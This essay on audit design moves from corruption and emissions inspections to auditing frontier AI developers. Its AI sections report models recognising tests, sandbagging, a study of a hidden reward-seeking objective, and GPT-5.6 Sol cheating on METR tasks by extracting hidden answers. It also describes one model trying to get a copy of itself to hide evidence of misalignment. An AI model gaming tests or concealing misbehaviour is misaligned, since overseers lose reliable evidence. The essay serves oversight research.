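Announcing an audit does less harm when evidence of the firm's conduct is still there when the inspector arrives. An inspector can check how much gravel builders put into a finished road, but can't measure the smoke a factory released the day before.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800 each. A village project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

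To measure theft, Olken sent a separate team of engineers once the roads were finished. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. Some material always gets lost in building, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, he judges this more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. Auditors visited some villages during construction, but missing spending was not significantly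 lower there than in villages still waiting for their first visit, so evidently most of the reduction came from the threat of an audit.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money disappeared when an audit was certain. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as an improperly kept ledger or a purchase made without the proper tender. These lapses were suspicious but didn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the chance of a serious penalty remained low. Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure.

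Officials could also predict that the auditors would examine accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project in audited villages than in others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken leans towards seeing these jobs as a substitute for stolen money, though some officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Varying what an audit covers can therefore matter as much as varying when it happens.

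A guaranteed audit might also make other people less watchful. Olken separately invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that greater participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages due to have one.

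### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, held together with the national lottery draw. Municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible, and most rounds picked 60. The audit agency then randomly selected which projects to inspect and sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. The auditors could not add projects on their own initiative. The agency published each report online and sent it to other federal bodies.

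Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities drawn for their first audit with others drawn in the same rounds that had been audited before. The lottery picked both groups, so they should have been alike in other respects. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and legal action against corruption was 20% more likely.

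Mayors did not know how many lotteries the government would hold in future, and Avis and colleagues think they judged their risk of an audit from experience, including their neighbours' experience. A mayor who knew the exact odds would have learned nothing about the next draw from the result of the last one. In places with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. If Avis and colleagues are right, a regulator that publicises its random audits can deter companies it has never visited.

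In a Brazilian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, Zamboni and Litschig studied 120 municipalities that learned in May 2009 that auditors would visit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing with signs of waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and colleagues found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian politicians, unlike Puerto Rican ones, could not anticipate their audits.

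The Brazilian evidence is less consistent further down the hierarchy. Avis and colleagues found that audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* examined how the same audits affected bureaucrats. It found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years.

### Why extra random inspections did little in Gujarat

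A second experiment in Gujarat initially seems to be evidence against random selection. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. Government inspectors made these visits, which were separate from the private audits in the earlier experiment. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 plants got the extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Inspectors did not choose which plants received these visits.

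The inspections went ahead as planned. Preliminary figures from 3ie (2019) show that visits rose from about two to four a year per plant and that inspectors cited more violations, but compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to which plants received the extra visits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The earlier experiment had also shown that Gujarat's regulator rarely imposed its heaviest penalties on plants only slightly over the limit, so an extra visit posed little threat to an ordinary plant.

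They then modeled how the regulator chooses plants, using the experiment to estimate the model's key quantities. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This result depends on both the model and the experiment. The regulator's information was still poor in absolute terms, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

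### Random and targeted audits together

Brazil's random audits covered municipalities that had previously had very little federal oversight, and an audit could lead to prosecution. In Gujarat, the extra random visits mostly went to plants that faced little risk of being penalized as a result.

Random and targeted audits also serve different purposes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants break the rules. An experienced inspector suspects 200 plants, of which 80 are violators. The other 20 violators are among the 800 plants the inspector does not suspect. The regulator can inspect 100 plants, and each inspection finds any violation that exists.

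| How the regulator uses 100 inspections | Violators found, on average | Can it estimate the overall violation rate? |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10 | Yes |
| All at suspected plants | 40 | No |
| 80 at suspected plants, 20 at others | 32.5 | Yes, roughly |

A regulator that inspected only suspected plants would find violations at 40% of them, but it could not tell whether the rate elsewhere was 2% or 20%. With the mixed plan, it finds 7 or 8 fewer violations, but it can estimate the rate in each group and weight the rates by group size to estimate the overall rate. Twenty inspections are too few for a precise figure, but if they turned up several serious violations, the regulator would know that it was missing many by relying on suspicion.

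If the inspector's suspicions are no better than guesses, targeting has no advantage, and targeted and random visits both find about 10. Targeting can do worse than random selection if the inspector takes bribes, because the inspector will never label plants that pay as suspicious, and only random visits would reach them. Assigning a share of visits at random, without letting inspectors override the selection, therefore also checks the inspectors, much as back-checks test an auditor.

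A regulator with long experience of an industry can reasonably devote most of its visits to suspected violators. A new regulator has little basis for suspicion, so it should start with more random checks and use the results to learn where to look. A regulator that can audit every frontier AI developer does not need to choose companies at random, but it can still randomly choose which days, models and records to check at each one.

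### Tests that the subject can recognise

Surprise audits don't help if the firm can recognise the test. Official emissions tests for cars used to take place entirely in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected these conditions from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn. The software then switched the pollution controls fully on, whereas in normal driving they did much less. A laboratory could have tested the cars on random days for years without detecting the difference.

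In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. Both cars had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted many times that limit on the road. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted to using the software. Zou compares the air-monitoring result with this case because in both the official reading was lower than the normal level of pollution.

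A company can get a similar result by submitting a different version of its product from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of AI models. An experimental version of one of them took second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. The downloadable version later ranked much lower. Meta had labelled the leaderboard entry as experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that the model was customised, and tightened its rules. The ranking affected little besides publicity, but the same substitution in a safety audit would invalidate the result.

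AI models can also recognise tests without being designed to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The rate varies by model and by how artificial the test looks. Developers sometimes count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

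A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. An auditor can check for a change by reporting results separately for the tests the model showed signs of recognising and for the rest. Suppose a model appears to recognise 80% of its tests, and takes a forbidden action in 1% of those and 6% of the others. The 6% is probably a better guide to real use than the overall rate of 2%, although the two sets of tests may also differ in difficulty or subject.

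Examining what the model does in real work is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. But a car emits exhaust on every journey, while few ordinary users ask a model for help with a biological weapon, so auditors can learn little from logs of real use about what it could do if someone did. They need artificial tests for rare dangers, and records of real use to check whether the model behaves in tests as it usually does.

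### Timing audits of AI developers

A pre-release evaluation is a scheduled audit, and the developer sets the date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They propose that auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes fastest.

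The simplest addition is a check that the tested model is the one in use. An auditor can run the file of model weights through a hash function, which produces a short code that is practically certain to change if anyone alters the file. If the tested model and the one on the company's servers produce the same code, this shows that their weights are identical. Hashing takes little computation, but the auditor has to see it done on the machines that serve users, or else rely on the company's word.

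Models with identical weights can behave differently, because instructions, filters and tools also shape what a model does. A developer may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the code for an innocent reason. The auditor can therefore also send the same questions to the tested copy and the public service. If the tested copy answers 2% of dangerous requests and the public version answers 10%, then sending 200 requests to each would produce about 4 answers from the tested copy and 20 from the public version, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The auditor has to repeat the comparison after updates, and should use ordinary accounts so that the company cannot give the questions special treatment.

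Internal deployment needs a different check because outsiders have no account through which to sample it. An auditor could compare the company's monitoring rules with its logs for randomly chosen sessions. Logs last, as the Indonesian roads do, so the auditor can announce the visit as long as nobody knows in advance which sessions it will choose and nobody can edit or delete records. If 5% of sessions went unmonitored, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

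Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare events. If something goes badly wrong in one session in a thousand, the same sample has only a 6% chance of including one of those sessions. An auditor looking for episodes like the Hugging Face attack would do better to follow up security alerts, complaints and reports from staff. Random sampling would still help by showing whether the company's alerts miss much.

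Sampling internal use is more burdensome than checking weights. Auditors have to read long technical records, some of which contain customers' data or trade secrets, and the company has to keep complete logs for longer than it otherwise might. Unannounced visits to staff also interrupt their work. A small random sample each month would limit the burden, and the auditor could enlarge it after finding a problem.

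An audit timed to a model's release may come after the firm has used the model internally for months. Audits during training address this gap. An auditor could test a saved copy of the model each time the computing power used in training passes a set level, and also test a few other saved copies chosen at random afterwards, when the firm can no longer prepare them.

Testing unfinished models takes computing power and scarce specialists, and waiting for the results could delay an expensive training run. An early copy may also lack abilities that the model gains later in training, so a good result cannot replace the final audit. If training continues during the tests, the delay is small, but the auditor may discover a dangerous ability only after the company has started using the model. Regulators could let routine tests run alongside training and make developers wait for results only before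 internal deployment.

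## What the auditor is allowed to examine

Even a well-timed audit misses whatever the auditor is not allowed to examine. An inspector who arrives at three in the morning but has to stay outside the factory gate can watch the chimney, but can't check whether anyone has tampered with the filter.

The detection probability, *d*, is the share of violations that leave a trace in what the auditor may examine, multiplied by the share of those that the auditor finds. Suppose half of a developer's possible violations show up in its model's answers, and the auditor finds 80% of them. Then *d* is 0.4. Testing much harder might raise the 80% to 95%, but *d* would reach only 0.475. If the developer instead opened its logs, so that 90% of violations left a trace, and the auditor still found 80% of those, *d* would be 0.72. In the earlier inspection game, with the other numbers unchanged, raising *d* from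 0.4 to 0.72 cuts the share of companies that shirk from 25% to 14%.

### From a customer account to staff interviews

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access makes possible. To see what each kind adds, suppose a developer says its new model cannot break into a well-defended computer network.

An auditor with an ordinary account can ask the released model to break into a system. This shows what the product does for a customer, but if the model refuses, the auditor can't tell whether it could have done so.

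To find out, the auditor needs the model without its safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If the public model breaks into none of 50 test networks and the helpful-only version breaks into 20, the developer's claim holds only if nobody gets past the safeguards.

The model's raw reasoning can help explain why it failed on the other 30. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text might show that the model ran out of ideas, or that it decided a poor result would be safer. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and an auditor can't distinguish it from inability by the score alone. The written reasoning doesn't capture everything the model computes, so a model may be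 sandbagging even if the text shows no sign of it.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples the auditor chooses, can reveal abilities that the model has but does not show. If training on a few solved break-ins raises the model's success rate from 40% to 80%, it probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which anyone who stole the weights could also do.

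Access to weights and activations lets the auditor look for information that the model represents internally but never reveals in its answers. The weights are fixed after training, while activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular question. An auditor could check whether the activations differ between test networks and real ones, which would be a sign that the model can recognise a test. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of neutral answers.

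Training data can show where an ability came from. For example, if the data included solutions to the test networks, the model may have memorized them, and its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other networks. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when the ability appeared, and therefore whether staff were using a capable model before anyone tested it.

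The auditor's own tests can't show whether the company reported everything it found. For example, a company might run the break-in test five times with different software tools, get success rates between 3% and 40%, and publish only the 3%. An auditor with access to internal test results would see all five rates, and system logs would show what the model did when employees used it.

Documents and interviews can then show what the company did with those results. A release checklist may record that the head of security approved the model, while in an interview the head of security recalls seeing the results an hour before the deadline. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor can better judge how far to trust a document by knowing who wrote it and what incentives they had.

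### Why questions and answers are not enough

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues published the first full case against relying on black-box access. Part of their argument concerns what a limited number of answers can prove. If an auditor asks 3,000 random questions from ordinary use and gets no dangerous answer, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A service that answers ten million questions a day could still give several thousand dangerous answers daily. People who want a dangerous answer also choose their questions deliberately, so the rate for them could be higher.

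White-box access lets the auditor search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can use the weights to calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would make a forbidden answer more or less likely. By repeating this calculation and adjusting the input each time, the auditor can find inputs that make the model fail, including apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. The method is harder to apply to text than to images, because words can't change by tiny amounts as colours can, but researchers have adapted it. Deeper access also lets the auditor test a filter separately from the model behind it.

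There is a reasonable case for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works regardless of the system's internal design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching an openly available model for weaknesses and trying the results on the closed models, which an auditor can do without the closed models' weights.

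Researchers have since tested auditors on models whose secrets the researchers already knew. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three uncovered the objective. According to one reader's notes on the paper, the fourth team could only query the model and had neither its weights nor its training data.

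According to the same notes, only two teams could use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features a person can recognise. One team therefore succeeded without them, which suggests that the training data may have mattered at least as much. With four teams, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

*Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a later exercise with less encouraging results. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed), and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one model correctly using black-box methods and probes for signs of deception in the activations, and two when it could also fine-tune the models. Deeper access raises the share of problems an auditor could find, but current methods may still miss most of them.

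### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

An auditor with considerable access can still fail to produce a usable estimate. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

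The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
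|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's risk assessment, and information about internal incidents. METR does not say which of these exposed the cheating. But its examples are things the model did in METR's own tests, so a record of the model's actions would probably have been enough to reveal the cheating. An evaluator with black-box access could have kept such a record if it ran the tests itself and read more than the scores.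 The raw reasoning would have helped METR judge whether the model knew it was breaking the rules.

METR could learn of the internal incidents only from OpenAI. In some of them, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intended.

METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI progress. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared the bad behaviour. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might only have learned to hide them better, and that evaluators could not check this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's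 conclusions, but that the public should not treat the work as formal oversight.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term in detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

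| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Working days | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read raw reasoning; switch filters off | Topics in and left out of the training data; instructions and tools given to the model; statements about internal tests; how safeguards work and perform | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
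| AL2 | Fine-tune it; change how it selects words; see word probabilities and filter responses | Detailed test methods; settings used in deployment | At least 20 | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect activations and gradients; fine-tune with their own training objective; examine filters directly | Detailed contents of training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

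Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to provide basic assurance and reveal mainly obvious weaknesses. AL2 should give more reliable estimates, partly because evaluators can see how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a forbidden answer with a particular word, an evaluator who can only read answers would have to ask about 1,000 times to see that word once, while an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read that chance after asking once. AL3 probably gives the most accurate results, because evaluators can also look for abilities and hidden behaviour that don't appear in the model's answers.

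In practice, outside evaluators often get less than AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Companies have at various times offered parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues judge that companies could offer all of it. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

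More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can't read thousands of pages of test reports. Some backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger, are very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

The labels can mislead because experts draw the lines between levels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box, meaning partial access to a model's internal workings. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the same three levels but moved raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could examine, which Casper and colleagues also say readers need to know to interpret the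 results.

### Four levels of assurance

Even complete access to one model leaves most of the company unexamined. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives in the company as a whole. The dates and costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible | Rough cost |
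|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with raw reasoning; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed models; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing power and decisions; interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
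| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

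An auditor at AAL-1 might report that it found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of tests. At AAL-2, it might confirm that it had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its release rules for one model. It would need AAL-3 to say that the company had not secretly carried out a large training run.

To support a claim that a company has disclosed all its models, the auditor has to account for the company's computing power. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its records show only 70, the auditor has to find out whether the other 30 went unused or went into an undisclosed model.

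Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of the time as AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. White-box access to a single model would not be enough for AAL-3, because the auditor would still need authority to examine the rest of the company.

Examining the whole company guards against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. For example, an auditor may correctly find that the main product is safe while a more dangerous research model runs elsewhere, or that the public service is secure while the servers that store the weights are not.

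In the inspection game, an audit that costs the regulator twice as much reduces violations only if it more than doubles the detection probability. This condition does not apply if the law fixes the audit rate or if the companies pay for the audits. The Brundage framework gives no detection probabilities, so nobody can yet say whether moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would meet the condition.

Casper is an author of all three papers, so the two frameworks are not independent confirmation of his argument.

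### Theft, leaks and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about deeper access. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Access to a model's outputs can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues that used word probabilities to uncover details of a model's size and architecture.

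*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of a model to cause harm, for different kinds of access. It is the report of a RUSI taskforce that consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and other organisations. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Permission to ask the model questions is among the least risky, though someone who asks enough of them can train a copy on the answers. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an audit ends make every kind of access more dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert call indicative. Google supported the project.

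The risk depends partly on whether the weights leave the developer's computers, which even white-box tests don't require. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor can run any analysis on the model without being able to copy the weights. The auditor could develop its tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Designing such an interface is difficult because some results, such as certain products of weights and activations, could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to settle any dispute.

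Auditors can also work at the company's offices, on its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors for on-site inspections. In company mergers, "clean teams" read rivals' confidential records in isolated "clean rooms" and take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could likewise keep people who have seen one developer's methods away from that developer's competitors.

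A company can also grant access in stages. An evaluator might start by querying the model, then get its activations only for a test that needs them, through an account that expires automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend such limits, along with session logs and computing environments that block data export. Staged access reduces what a thief could take, but it can obstruct an audit if the company decides when the next stage begins. The two sides should agree on the conditions for each stage before the audit starts.

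A secure enclave can protect the auditor's test questions as well as the developer's weights. It is an isolated area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer puts in the weights, the auditor puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides have to trust the chip's design.

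No arrangement eliminates the risk that auditors will leak what they learn. But developers already take a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a rival. This comparison is fairest when auditors face penalties for leaks similar to those employees face, and creating such penalties may require legislation.

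### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography could let a developer prove how its model answered a question without showing anyone the weights. The method, called a zero-knowledge proof, has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. It reveals nothing useful about them, but the developer can't later match it to different weights.
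2. The auditor supplies a question. The developer runs the model and returns the answer with a mathematical proof.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

If the proof passes, the auditor can be practically certain that the committed weights, run in the stated way on that question, produced that answer. The developer could not have substituted a safer model or edited the result.

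The main drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is the computing power they require. A large model performs billions of calculations for each word, and the developer has to turn them into a form that the proof can cover. This takes far more computation than running the model, although checking the finished proof takes comparatively little. Charnock and colleagues list zero-knowledge proofs among the tools that probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at large scale.

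An auditor could reduce the cost by asking for only a few proofs. The developer would first commit to all its test answers, and the auditor would then choose at random which ones the developer must prove. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the answers, 30 proofs would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The sample would probably miss rare falsifications, just as a sample of session logs would miss rare events.

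A valid proof covers only the calculation that the developer committed to. If that calculation leaves out filters and software tools, the deployed system may behave differently. A company could also prove every answer from one model while its staff used another that it had never committed to. To discover the second model, an auditor would need records of the company's computing power or an employee willing to disclose it. Nor does a valid proof show that the answer is safe, that the questions were good or that the model failed to recognise the test.

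## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An auditor who works in the developer's offices is more likely to find those records and meet that employee. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with some of the access its staff have. Within about two months, both companies had announced agreements, but the terms were very different.

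### From the pledges to the contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea on 12 September in an essay that urged AI companies to slow down. He said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

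On 13 October, Reuters reported that the private negotiations had gone differently. According to two people familiar with them, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

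Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, so the terms that emerged later are better evidence of what the companies would accept.

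### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and the same level of access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November, and said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House Accord. The table compares the three agreements whose public terms are most detailed.

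| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developer | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Data | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
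| Interviews | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names | None listed |
| Grounds for refusing a request | The three excluded categories | Technical feasibility, security, intellectual property | OpenAI's discretion |
| Publication | METR decides | Two reports; OpenAI must attest to interview evidence, or Apollo must establish it independently | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
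| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | METR may publicly contest redactions | Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |

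Apollo's scope is narrow but includes training. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether demanding tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies until recently brought in outside reviewers only shortly before release. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gives an example of what such reviewers could miss. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only someone with the training records can tell whether the company trained it to pass that test.

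UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on security and other grounds, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable file may also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI decides which reason applies.

METR's first task at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the run. Choosing the run by size makes it harder for OpenAI to offer the one with the fewest apparent problems, but METR would not see a problem that arose in a smaller run.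 OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its researchers will study models' internal workings and help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may make the models safer, but it gives a regulator little assurance about OpenAI, because Goodfire is helping to build the systems an auditor would judge.

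Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

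A company has good reason to give an unfamiliar organisation limited access at first. But the first-tier evaluator knows that its promotion depends on the company it is reviewing, which must also approve its report, so it has an incentive to report favourably. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance and basing them only on security and technical skill.

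Public accounts of the agreements do not say who can end them early. If the developer can, the evaluator's other rights last only as long as the developer allows. A short agreement creates a similar problem even if nobody ends it early. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a fuller assessment planned for early 2027, whose details are not yet settled, so Transluce will probably be negotiating its next round of access while it writes up the first.

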